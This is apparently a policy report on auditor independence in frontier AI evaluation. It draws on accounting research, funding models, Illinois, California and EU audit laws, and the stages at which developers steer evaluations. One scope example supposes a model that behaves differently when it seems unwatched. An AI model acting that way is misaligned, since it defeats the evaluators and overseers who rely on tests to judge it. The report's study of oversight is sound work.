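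The results are better evidence that taking someone's side distorts judgment, even when the fee is fixed, than that pay has no effect. With only 56 advisers spread over six combinations of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. The advisers' job was also to help one side, which an auditor is not supposed to do.

Expertise may make auditors less biased. *Can expertise mitigate auditors' unintentional biases?* reports an experiment in which expertise reduced unconscious bias among European auditors deciding whether a company could stay in business. Time on the job is probably not enough, since Moore and colleagues found that years of auditing experience made no difference to the answers of the auditors they studied.

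MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* draws a very pessimistic conclusion from the psychology of bias, and traces many of the difficulties to organisations hiring, paying and even firing their own auditors. "Impossibility" seems too strong given the evidence from Gujarat, where the same firms reported much more truthfully when their incentives changed. But those firms were reporting measurements that somebody else could repeat. Bias can more easily affect a judgment about whether a risk is acceptable, and is harder to detect there.

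### Factory inspections, credit ratings and consulting fees

Many clothing, toy and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for problems such as child labour, underpayment and blocked fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one auditing company. When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported 8% fewer violations than when the brand paid (an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5).

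This comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to separating payment from selection, because the brands nearly always decided both which factories to audit and who would pay. Interviewees told the researchers that this decision didn't depend on how many violations a factory had. Still, the brands did not decide at random, and Short and colleagues included the payer only as a control in a study of other influences. No one repeated the inspections, so it is unclear whether the missing violations existed.

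The effect of payment, at 8%, was similar in size to that of the team's make-up. Teams of men and women reported 7% more violations than all-male teams. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer. The false reports in Gujarat are a different measure, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but 8% is small enough to suggest that changing who pays may not achieve much on its own.

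Credit ratings raise the same problem, because a company that sells bonds often pays the agency that rates them, while investors rely on the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. In another 2011 study, Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt products more accurately than its more commercial ratings team, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

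Both studies point to the hope of more business as part of the problem. In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge companies upfront for ratings. This protects the fee for the current rating, but a company that dislikes the result can still hire another agency next time.

Evidence on fees for consulting and other extra services is mixed. Short and colleagues cite work by Pierce and Toffel that found inspectors were more lenient when they had lucrative opportunities to sell other services. In financial auditing, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson reported in 2002 that companies paying relatively more for non-audit services showed more signs of managing their earnings. But two years later, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz found no consistent link between such fees and later corrections to the accounts, and companies that paid more for tax services had fewer corrections.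 One possible reason is that tax work teaches auditors about the company, which raises the first factor in DeAngelo's formula, the chance of finding a flaw, even if it lowers the second, the chance of reporting it. The case for banning extra services therefore depends on the service.

### How AI evaluators are funded

Public information about what developers pay their evaluators is scarce. Brundage and colleagues report that the public rarely sees the contract terms under which developers grant access. Government institutes are generally funded by public budgets, commercial evaluators by customer fees, and non-profits by donations and sometimes contract work. Outsiders usually find it hard to work out how much of an evaluator's income comes from the developers it assesses.

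METR is more open than most about its funding. Most of its money comes from donations by foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled charitable funds, and the UK AI Security Institute also funds it. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It refuses company money, and also donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does accept free model time in the form of tokens, the units of text by which developers price use of their models, and it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

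By refusing fees, METR avoids a financial dependence on individual clients that would be hard to prevent in such a small market. Brundage and colleagues named six developers when they compared practice in January. If an evaluator were funded entirely by equal fees from those six, each would supply 16.7% of its revenue. METR has run pilot risk assessments with five companies, and if these had been its only source of income and had paid equally, each would have supplied 20%.

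Accountants would regard either figure as a warning. The IESBA Code requires extra safeguards if a listed company or similar client supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years running. British rules generally stop a firm from auditing a listed company that regularly supplies more than 10%. The evaluator would need seven equal clients to get below 15% and eleven to get below 10%, and there may not be eleven frontier developers willing to hire it. With six equal clients, it would have to earn at least 10% of its revenue from other sources to stay within the 15% threshold, or 40% to stay within the 10% threshold.

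A large consultancy such as Accenture would easily pass both tests. But a limit measured across a whole firm can miss a team of twenty whose jobs depend on one developer, just as an accounting firm's size does not protect the independence of a partner with one big client. These limits also assume that clients act separately, so they offer little protection if all six developers would prefer an undemanding evaluator.

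Free tokens could count towards the same limits. Suppose an evaluator receives $10 million in donations and $3 million worth of free tokens, half of them from one developer. That developer supplies $1.5 million of the evaluator's $13 million in resources, or 11.5%, without paying it anything. The evaluator's dependence is better measured by what it would have to pay to replace the tokens than by what they cost the developer to provide, which may be much less.

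### Access as a form of payment

An evaluator can buy tokens for a developer's released model, but it cannot buy early use of an unreleased one, raw chains of thought or interviews with staff. Without this access, it may publish less of interest, find it harder to recruit, and eventually have less to offer its donors. The prospect of keeping the access can therefore influence the evaluator in the same way as the prospect of another fee, even if the developer never mentions withdrawing access.

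In the second experiment by Moore and colleagues, the advisers who hoped for future business are a rough parallel. Only 17% of them approved their client's public valuation without comment, compared with about half of the other advisers, but two thirds of the changes they suggested would have made the valuation more favourable to the client. The group was small, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the result illustrates that an adviser can suggest many changes and still favour the client.

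Anthropic gave METR access for an eleven-week study about three months after METR had publicly criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports, which is evidence against a simple exchange of access for praise. But this is one relationship, and METR is unusually well known, so dropping it might have embarrassed Anthropic. A less prominent evaluator that also needed the fee would have more to lose, and if it softened a report to keep its access, outsiders probably wouldn't find out.

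Access is also harder to replace than money. A donor can make up for a lost fee, but only the developer can open its systems, and it can refuse unless a law compels it. Changing who pays would therefore leave the auditor dependent on the developer for access.

### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, they want mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement so that developers cannot shop around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. The money could come from four other sources, but each would make the auditor dependent on a different funder.

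| Source of money | Who would probably choose the evaluator | New dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | The insurer, or the developer from the insurer's list | On companies that want to sell policies, and care mainly about losses they cover |
| A levy on developers | Whoever the law names, possibly still the developer | On the lawmakers who set the rate, and on a few large payers who will lobby them |
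| A pool run by a regulator | The regulator | On the regulator's budget, skill and political masters |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator offers its services, and the developer decides whether to admit it | On the donors' interests and continued goodwill |

Insurers are an attractive choice because they pay for accidents and so want to know how likely accidents are. The evidence from auditors and factories also suggests that checks are stricter when they are done for somebody who would bear the loss. But a developer could look for an insurer with a lenient evaluator, and insurers competing for its business might offer one. An insurer also has little reason to investigate harms that its policy excludes, or damage far above its maximum payout. The exclusions could be large for AI. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have been asking governments to let them exclude AI risks, and the researchers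 want governments to settle the matter quickly.

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board already gets most of its money from a levy, or compulsory charge, on public companies and brokers. Under a similar levy on AI developers, no developer could stop paying because it disliked a finding. However, if developers continued to choose their evaluators, an evaluator paid from the levy would still have a reason to become known as lenient.

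A regulator's pool would be closest to the Gujarat experiment, since the regulator could select evaluators, pay them and check their work. It would also concentrate power in one body. A government that wants its AI companies to succeed may not welcome bad news about them, and evaluators would soon learn this. Duflo and colleagues worry that their results could fade over time if, for example, the people repeating the measurements began colluding with the auditors.

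Random assignment would also be harder for AI audits than it was in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms could all measure the same pollutants. An AI evaluator that specialises in biological dangers may know little about computer security, so a regulator would have to draw lots within each specialism, sometimes from only two or three candidates. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor needs time to learn about a client, and AI auditing is surely one of them.

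Checking would work better for some AI evaluations than for others. If the developer keeps a copy of the model, a second evaluator can rerun the same test on the same version, and the regulator could pay a bonus when the scores agree. But two evaluators can agree on every score and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release, and AI has no equivalent of the engineering college to settle the disagreement. For such judgements, checking how the evaluator reached its conclusion may be more practical. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Oversight Board, that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation.

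Philanthropic funding needs no new law and already supports METR. Its main weakness is scale, since donors may be reluctant to pay for routine checks on companies that can easily afford them. Donors may also prefer certain findings. A donor who fears AI may prefer an alarming report to a dull one, and a donor who made a fortune from AI may prefer the opposite. Having many donors with different interests reduces this risk, and METR's donors are fairly varied. But a sceptical developer could still reasonably ask who they are, just as a sceptical investor asks who pays the auditor.

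Gujarat's 2015 compromise may be the easiest to copy, because it requires no new source of money. Developers would pay a fixed fee, someone else would assign the evaluator, and a third party would repeat some of the evaluator's work. Few companies are likely to keep admitting an evaluator they did not choose unless they have to.

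## What laws and voluntary standards require of AI auditors

Illinois will be the first US state to make AI developers hire an outside auditor, starting in 2028. As of December 2026, no state requires frontier developers to undergo an audit. *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that California and New York law have no equivalent to the Illinois requirement. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate frontier developers but rely on the developer's own account. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that such laws generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them.

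The law requires an accountant who audits a public company to be independent, and the company cannot waive that requirement. Whether AI auditors have a similar duty depends on whom each law or standard binds, how it defines independence, what it leaves to the developer and who enforces it. Enforcement matters because several of these rules describe the auditor but impose their obligations on someone else.

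### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's main section. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model, and send summaries of the risks from its internal use of AI to the state. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

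The independence rules bar the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bar the developer from making the fee depend on the result. The auditor's work must be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the auditor must have experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. Within these limits, the developer chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee, and can choose a different auditor the following year.

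The Act does not define "financial interest". If the term covers only shares and loans, a consultancy could earn ten times as much from advising a developer as from auditing it and still qualify as an auditor. If it covers any significant financial benefit, it might exclude an evaluator that relies on free use of developers' models, as METR does. The Act also does not expressly bar auditors from auditing controls they designed, or their employees from joining the developer as soon as the audit ends. The Act's reference to auditing standards may fill some of these gaps, since accountants' standards require independence, but it is unclear how a court would apply them to an evaluator that is not an accounting firm.

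The auditor has a right to all "materials" it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or use of the models. If Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, is right that auditors chiefly need access to people, this is a serious omission. The developer may also make the auditor read documents on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying, to protect trade secrets or security. These limits are reasonable for a document about how the developer guards its model weights, but an auditor that cannot keep notes will find it hard to defend its conclusion a year later against a developer that has all the files.

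The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself, for reasons that include trade secrets and public safety, and must describe and justify them as far as those reasons allow. The state's Attorney General also has a right only to a version with the permitted redactions. However, the Act exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected the state to obtain some. If these rules had applied to METR's autumn study of Anthropic, the company could probably have withheld much of the same evidence as a trade secret.

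The audit measures compliance, but the developer writes much of what it must comply with. The developer's framework must describe the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses those thresholds. A developer that sets lax thresholds and follows them could therefore pass.

The ban on misleading statements lets the auditor go further, because it is in the same section of the Act and so falls within the audit. An auditor could ask whether a developer's claim that its risks are low is misleading, which is close to what METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's February report. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so showing that the developer's argument is weak would not be enough.

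If the audit does not happen, or is not independent, the Attorney General can seek a penalty from the developer of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer just over the revenue threshold, those maximums are about 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers they are far less. The Illinois General Assembly set no penalty for the auditor, so the state cannot fine a lenient auditor under the Act. It also cannot remove one from a register, because Illinois has no register of AI auditors. A lenient auditor may still damage its reputation.

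### Registered auditors in California

California enacted two laws about AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. Under the first, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who wants to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from January 2029 must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

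In California, a registered auditor may not conduct an audit if it has an interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. The SEC's general standard is similar, but it refers to an investor who knows all the facts, while California's does not specify whose expectations count. A reasonable fee is not by itself a prohibited interest. The auditor also may not evaluate a system or control that it materially helped to design, build or operate. This rule addresses the self-review threat that Illinois left open.

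The auditor's report must describe anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. If a developer kept the auditor from speaking to staff, the auditor would have to disclose that limitation to the developer in writing. But the law does not require anyone to publish the report, so third-party users might never learn of the limitation.

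Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor to the agency, which may investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. The agency must first give the auditor notice and a chance to correct the problem. The law also protects the auditor's employees, including junior staff, if they report a breach.

An earlier draft would have barred auditors from accepting a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. This is a real concession because the developers are likely future employers for these specialists, and an auditor who hopes to be hired soon after the audit has much the same reason to be agreeable as one who is already negotiating a job.

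AB 1405 also does not cover every AI audit. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is covered only if it forms part of a check on legal compliance. When auditors register, they must list the California laws under which they work, so "state law" in AB 1405 probably means California law, and an audit of compliance with Illinois law alone might not be covered.

The California and Illinois audits are likely to overlap. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow a published framework, so an auditor would examine many of the same controls for both states. If both laws applied, they could conflict. California requires the auditor to keep the documents that support its results for at least ten years, while Illinois lets the developer stop the auditor from keeping materials. Storing the documents at the developer's offices might satisfy both laws, but the developer would then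 hold the evidence about itself.

The second law, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates an optional status, "independent verification organization", for auditors with recognised expertise in AI risk. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. It must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest and has "no operational or management dependence" on the companies it assesses. The applicant may charge those companies market rates, but not a fee that depends on the result. A California State Senate press release calls the scheme voluntary, and the law states that it does not require any developer to hire such an organisation.

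An earlier draft also ruled out financial dependence. Dropping that condition is understandable in a market with so few clients, but the remaining rule against operational dependence may still cause problems. Most evaluators need a developer's computers to study an unreleased model, which counts as operational dependence if the term is read literally. The agency will have to interpret the rule so that it excludes evaluators who are too dependent on a developer to risk displeasing it, but not everyone who needs access.

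### Audits of online platforms in Europe

The European Union already requires large online platforms to be audited by an independent auditor. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, makes very large platforms and search engines pay for an audit of their compliance at least once a year. According to EU Reporter, the 19 services that the EU designated in April 2023 were due to have a first audit by about the end of August 2024. Google and Meta run such services. The audits can cover the services' algorithms, but they are not audits of frontier models.

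| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | EU, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 2028 | 2029 | Already in force |
| Who must undergo an audit | Large frontier developers | Nobody, under this law | Very large platforms and search engines |
| Financial ties | No financial interest in either direction | None that would reasonably be expected to impair independence | No conflicts of interest |
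| Fee that depends on the result | Banned | No express ban | Banned |
| Other work for the audited company | No express rule | May not audit its own work | No related services for 12 months before or after |
| Moving between jobs | No express rule | No job talks during the audit; a 12-month gap for people who worked on the subject at the audited company | No express rule |
| Longest run with one auditor | No limit | No limit | Ten years |
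| Who answers for a breach | The developer | The auditor | The platform |

The audited company can choose its own auditor under all three laws. In Europe, it must verify that the auditor is independent before signing a contract. This makes the company responsible for a bad choice, but it also means the party with the most to gain from a lenient auditor does the first check.

The European rules on what other work an auditor may do for a client are the strictest. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which fills in the details of Article 37, says that disqualifying services include advice on internal controls and even isolated tests of a content moderation system for the platform's own purposes. Under a similar rule for AI, an evaluator that privately tested a developer's safeguards in spring could not audit them in autumn. With so few qualified evaluators,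 some developers might struggle to find an auditor. But the rule would also prevent a company from repeatedly hiring an evaluator for testing and then asking it for an independent opinion.

Platforms must give auditors relevant data and access to their premises, and answer oral and written questions. The Commission's explanatory recitals also mention interviews with staff and access to testing environments. Platforms may not use contract terms, incentives or guidance to influence which tests the auditor runs or what it concludes. The EU is trying to have the client supply evidence without influencing the auditor's judgment. Daoust and Malsch's interviews suggest that this is hard, because a well-ordered file can do both.

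The Commission's own rules still give the platform some influence over its audit. Many duties under the Digital Services Act are broad, so an auditor needs a more specific measure of whether a platform has met them. The recitals state that the auditor should base its criteria on the benchmarks the platform itself uses to monitor compliance. For example, a platform might aim to deal with 80% of complaints within two weeks, and do so. An auditor who thinks two weeks is too long should still find the platform compliant by its own benchmark and mark the conclusion "positive with comments".

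Such a comment could have some effect, although the platform's conclusion would still begin with the word "positive". Article 37 requires a platform whose overall audit opinion is less than "positive" to respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month and to justify any it does not follow.

In Gujarat, the law fixed the limit for particles in boiler smoke, so an auditor who wanted to please a plant that exceeded it had to invent a reading. A platform that sets itself an easy benchmark can get a favourable result even from an auditor who measures everything correctly. Repeat measurements, which worked well in Gujarat, would not detect this problem. The rules give platforms the opportunity to do this, though their wording cannot establish how often it happens. Frontier developers have a similar opportunity when they set their own risk thresholds.

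New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires audits of AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. An auditor's independence makes no difference for tools that fall outside the law's definition. The Illinois Act is also narrow. It concerns events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. An auditor could do perfect work under it without examining whether a model gives teenagers dangerous advice.

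### Codes and standards for evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign, addresses model evaluation more directly. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), signatories should give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Under the Code, "appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but the Code does not specify what any of these requires in practice.

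Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each of three terms. They match "best practice" with black-box access and minimal information, which they think may suit minor updates and low-risk models. They match "state of the art" with gray-box access and substantial information, for models considerably more capable than the last. They match "more innovative" with white-box access and comprehensive information, for very large advances or cases where the release decision depends on the result.

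These levels describe current practice more than they recommend it. Casper, a co-author, had argued in 2024 that black-box access was far from sufficient for a rigorous audit. A developer could therefore keep its promise of "best practice" while giving evaluators access that one of the leading researchers on the subject thinks inadequate. It could also give them little time and still keep that promise. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

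Charnock and colleagues also take seriously developers' worries that an evaluator working for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how between them, and that partial access to a model's internals can reveal its size and design. They think developers can probably manage these risks with secure interfaces, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms, as companies in other industries do. This is plausible, though the developer would then control the room where the evaluator works.

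AEF-1, a standard that Stosz and others published in 2025, sets "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations, including technical access "sufficient" to assess the characteristics in question. "Sufficient" is nearly as vague as "appropriate", but it ties access to the claim that the evaluator is supposed to check. An evaluator can reasonably object that a week of black-box testing is not sufficient to support a particular conclusion. Charnock and colleagues point out that a shared standard should also save time on negotiating terms. AEF-1 has no legal force of its own, so an evaluator that wants to hold a developer to it has to put it in the contract or turn down the work.

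Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits rather than auditors. They recommend the first level, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI in general, and want the leading developers to reach the second soon. At the second level, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the whole company as well as its models. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

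Grading helps readers distinguish between favourable audits. An insurer, for example, should put less weight on one that took the developer's documents on trust. None of the three laws uses the levels, but the Illinois Act requires the report to describe its methods and the information the auditor reviewed, so a knowledgeable reader could estimate the level. The EU's platform audits are meant to provide "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute confidence that the audit has missed no misstatement. A legislature that required reasonable assurance in a law on frontier AI might be asking for more than anyone can yet honestly provide.

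Two other recommendations by Brundage and colleagues would correct weaknesses in the laws. They want auditors to be able to define their own criteria, instead of only confirming that a company has met the criteria it chose. They also want audit findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. AI systems can change within days of an audit, so the yearly report Illinois requires could be out of date for most of the year.

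Some of the people behind these proposals stand to gain from them. The paper has co-authors who work at UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products, and at the AI Underwriting Company, which has its own certification for AI agents. Stosz works at Transluce, which evaluates models. Such conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a small field, and the proposals would make evaluators' work more demanding as well as giving them more of it.

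### The White House accord

Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to complete any work.

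The order of these deadlines is odd, because the companies will hire their auditors a month before they must have the standards that the auditors would presumably check. An auditor who starts in early January may find the client still drafting, and the client will naturally ask for advice. An auditor who helps write the standards and then judges whether they are adequate is reviewing its own work, although the same help would be sensible co-production on a consulting project. Even an auditor who doesn't help with the drafting will be checking the company against standards that the company wrote.

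Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define independence, say who is qualified to do the assessments, or explain how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers, she argues, could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of vastly different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, and independent review of the assessors' work. Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance. Rules that favour accredited firms would benefit her business and could shut out small non-profits that understand the models better. But the gap she describes is real, and Brundage and colleagues propose much the same remedies.

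Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the government task force that agreed on the deadlines with the companies. He also chaired the SEC when it amended its auditor independence rule in 2020, so the administration has someone who knows how to define auditor independence. It may have preferred a loose agreement that six rivals would sign. A first round of audits under loose terms could still be valuable if the companies disclose which auditors they hired, what else they pay them for, and what the auditors saw.

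### Further proposals and objections

In the United States, state and federal legislators, the executive branch and the AI industry have proposed several approaches to assessing AI. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes some proposals that would require audits of particular uses of AI, and others that would build up a market of private verifiers. Others would create one independent body to test models, have a government agency approve systems before release, or place outsiders inside AI companies.

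These options differ most in how much choice they leave the developer. A market of verifiers lets it shop around. A single testing body removes that choice, but if the body is slow or mistaken, nobody else can step in. Requiring an agency's approval gives the evaluator the most power, because the developer needs the agency's consent and not just its opinion. This also gives the developer the most reason to lobby the agency.

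Virginia is behind Illinois and California. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors, and legislators could consider a bill in early 2027. The Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on the Illinois and California laws, expects AI auditors to work much as accounting firms do, with their reputations at stake.

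Illinois will let a developer comply with a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state law, provided that it requires independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A federal standard that required only self-reporting would not qualify. Congress could still override the state law.

CDT supports outside assessment but warns that a badly designed system could leave out the most important risks and do more to protect AI companies than people. The original version of SB 813 could have had this effect. Certification would have given a developer a defence against lawsuits over harm its model had caused, so developers would have had a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. A later draft reduced the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. Under the final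 law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

Another objection is that the science of AI evaluation is not ready. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Without agreed criteria, readers will have trouble telling an independent auditor's honest opinion from a dishonest one.

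Industry is also concerned about cost, and Desai argues that smaller developers must be able to afford the process. The Illinois threshold of $500 million in revenue largely resolves this concern for frontier models, but hospitals might make similar demands of a small company that sells them AI, even without a law.

### Who owes a duty now

Licensed accountants have the clearest legal duty of independence of any AI auditors today when they give a formal opinion on an AI company's controls. That duty comes from their accounting licence rather than from any AI law. California's AB 1405 relies on it. The law treats accountants who follow their profession's rules as having met its new independence standards, and it leaves the state's accountancy board to investigate them. Other auditors who do covered work in California will have a comparable duty once registration becomes compulsory in 2029.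 Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute differ because they answer to the governments that fund them.

Other paid evaluators have at most a contractual duty to be independent. Firms that audit platforms under the Digital Services Act must meet its conditions to be eligible, and the Commission expects platforms to write those conditions into the contract. Illinois auditors will be in a similar position from 2028. Both laws prevent the audited company from waiving the auditor's independence, though they are enforced mainly against the company.

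Auditors hired under the White House accord will not have even that support, unless they are accountants. If their contracts require independence, the developer will be best placed to enforce the requirement, but it may benefit from a breach. The auditor and developer could also agree to drop the clause.

Many evaluators have no enforceable duty of independence. They include researchers who test a released model through an ordinary account, though these researchers also need very little from the developer. METR could drop its policy of refusing developers' money without breaking any of these laws. Its public criticism of Anthropic suggests that an evaluator can be independent without a legal duty. The duty matters more for evaluators without a known track record, several of which may soon sign their first contracts.

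If an auditor turns out to have been compromised, the people who relied on its report will have few remedies. The Illinois Act gives them no right to sue over a violation, although it does not affect their rights under other laws. A hospital or insurer would have to show under general law that the auditor was negligent or fraudulent, probably without access to the evidence the auditor saw.

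## How developers shape an evaluation, stage by stage

Few laws govern how an AI evaluation should proceed, so the developer and the evaluator settle most of the details between them. An engagement usually starts with scope and contract, then moves through testing and questions to a draft and publication. The evaluator needs something from the developer at every stage. Bettencourt and colleagues, who set out the duties of a good client, would expect the developer to be open and to help solve problems as they come up.

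Some of this help supplies evidence, and some of it shapes the evaluator's judgment. A developer supplies evidence when it provides material that the evaluator can examine, compare with other material and, if necessary, reject. It shapes judgment when it decides what counts as evidence or what the evaluator concludes. For example, a developer supplies evidence when it sends a complete log of a model's test results, but shapes judgment when it tells the evaluator to use only last week's results, even if the instruction comes in the same email and for a good reason.

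Many contributions do both, like the orderly files that finance staff prepare for their auditors. It therefore matters whether the evaluator could have checked a contribution or managed without it, and whether readers will know about it.

| Stage | What only the developer can supply | What it can steer | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A list of its models and how it uses them | Which risks the evaluator examines | The evaluator can widen the scope, and reports any refusal |
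| Contract | Permission to begin | What the evaluator may say later | Both sides settle publication rights before work starts |
| Model version and access | The unreleased model, and time with it | How much ability the tests can reveal | The report states the version, the limits and the number of days |
| Technical help | Its own best methods for using the model | The measured score | The evaluator tries both methods and reports both results |
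| Questions | Staff and internal records | How the evaluator interprets the evidence | Separate interviews, checked against records |
| Draft review | Corrections of fact | Tone and conclusions | Written comments and a published list of changes |
| Redaction and publication | Knowledge of which details are sensitive | What readers can check | The evaluator describes each important gap |

### Scope

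The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report, the fullest account from the developers' side, suggests that a targeted check of the developer's own work may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while models close to one might also need tests that the evaluator designs. This is a sensible use of a small number of evaluators, but the developer's own tests usually establish how far a model is from the threshold. If those tests miss an ability, the developer will order only the targeted check for a model that also needed the evaluator's tests.

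The Forum also recommends giving people who attack a model's safeguards a list of its known weaknesses, so that they don't spend time rediscovering them. The list is useful evidence and may save days, but it can also discourage them from looking in certain places, as the controller did when he told his former trainees where they didn't need to look. An evaluator can get most of the benefit safely by using the list but retesting a few of the weaknesses that the developer says it has fixed.

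Declaring a topic out of scope supplies no evidence, so it is the clearest case of a developer deciding what counts. Still, every evaluation needs limits, and a narrow one can be honest. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states at the top that it was based only on Anthropic's internal report and was "relatively lightweight", so readers know not to treat it as a test of the models.

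An exclusion is more worrying if the developer makes it after the evaluator has asked about the excluded topic. Suppose an evaluator testing a model's hacking ability notices that the model behaves differently when it seems to think nobody is watching, and asks about it. The developer replies that the contract covers only hacking. That may be true, but the evaluator now knows of a gap in its evidence and should report the refusal. Accountants call this a scope limitation, and a serious one prevents them from giving a clean opinion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust the scope as issues emerge, which would take this decision away from the developer.

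A developer can also narrow an evaluation by choosing which question to answer. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, it objected, among other things, that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work. An evaluator who had only checked Anthropic's answer to the question Anthropic chose might have missed this.

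### The contract

The contract determines what the evaluator may say at the end, when the two sides are most likely to disagree. Anthropic had the right to veto the review that Jurkovic and colleagues published in October 2026, or to redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. They expected different terms in future.

A veto matters even if the developer rarely uses it. If evaluators write ten reviews and the developer blocks the three harsh ones, readers will see seven honest, favorable reviews and get a badly mistaken impression of the whole set. With only a right to redact, the developer would have to let the harsh reviews appear with gaps in them, so replacing a veto with a right to redact is a larger concession than it may seem.

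In November 2025, OpenAI said publicly that it reviewed evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depended on the result. These are reasonable purposes, but a right to correct facts is much weaker than a right to approve the whole text. In a note in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR said that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. METR's Lucas Sato later listed what METR had redacted, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. This is reassuring about that report, but OpenAI still had an approval power it did not need for checking facts.

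Confidentiality also limits what evaluators say outside their reports. METR tells its staff not to comment on developers using non-public information. Staff may make specific points about a company's published safety policy, for example, but should avoid blanket statements such as "no lab is close to being able to do this". METR considers even confirming that it lacks access to something a possible slip, because people can infer what it does have. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, and only the researchers involved know which developer it came from.

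These precautions make it easier for a developer to trust METR with its secrets. They also mean that outsiders probably won't hear from METR's staff that a developer refused a request or was slow to answer, unless METR puts it in a report. Evaluators therefore need the right to disclose refusals in writing, and they should get it before they start. Once an evaluator has spent two months on a study, it has a strong reason to accept poor terms so that it can publish something.

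### Model version and access
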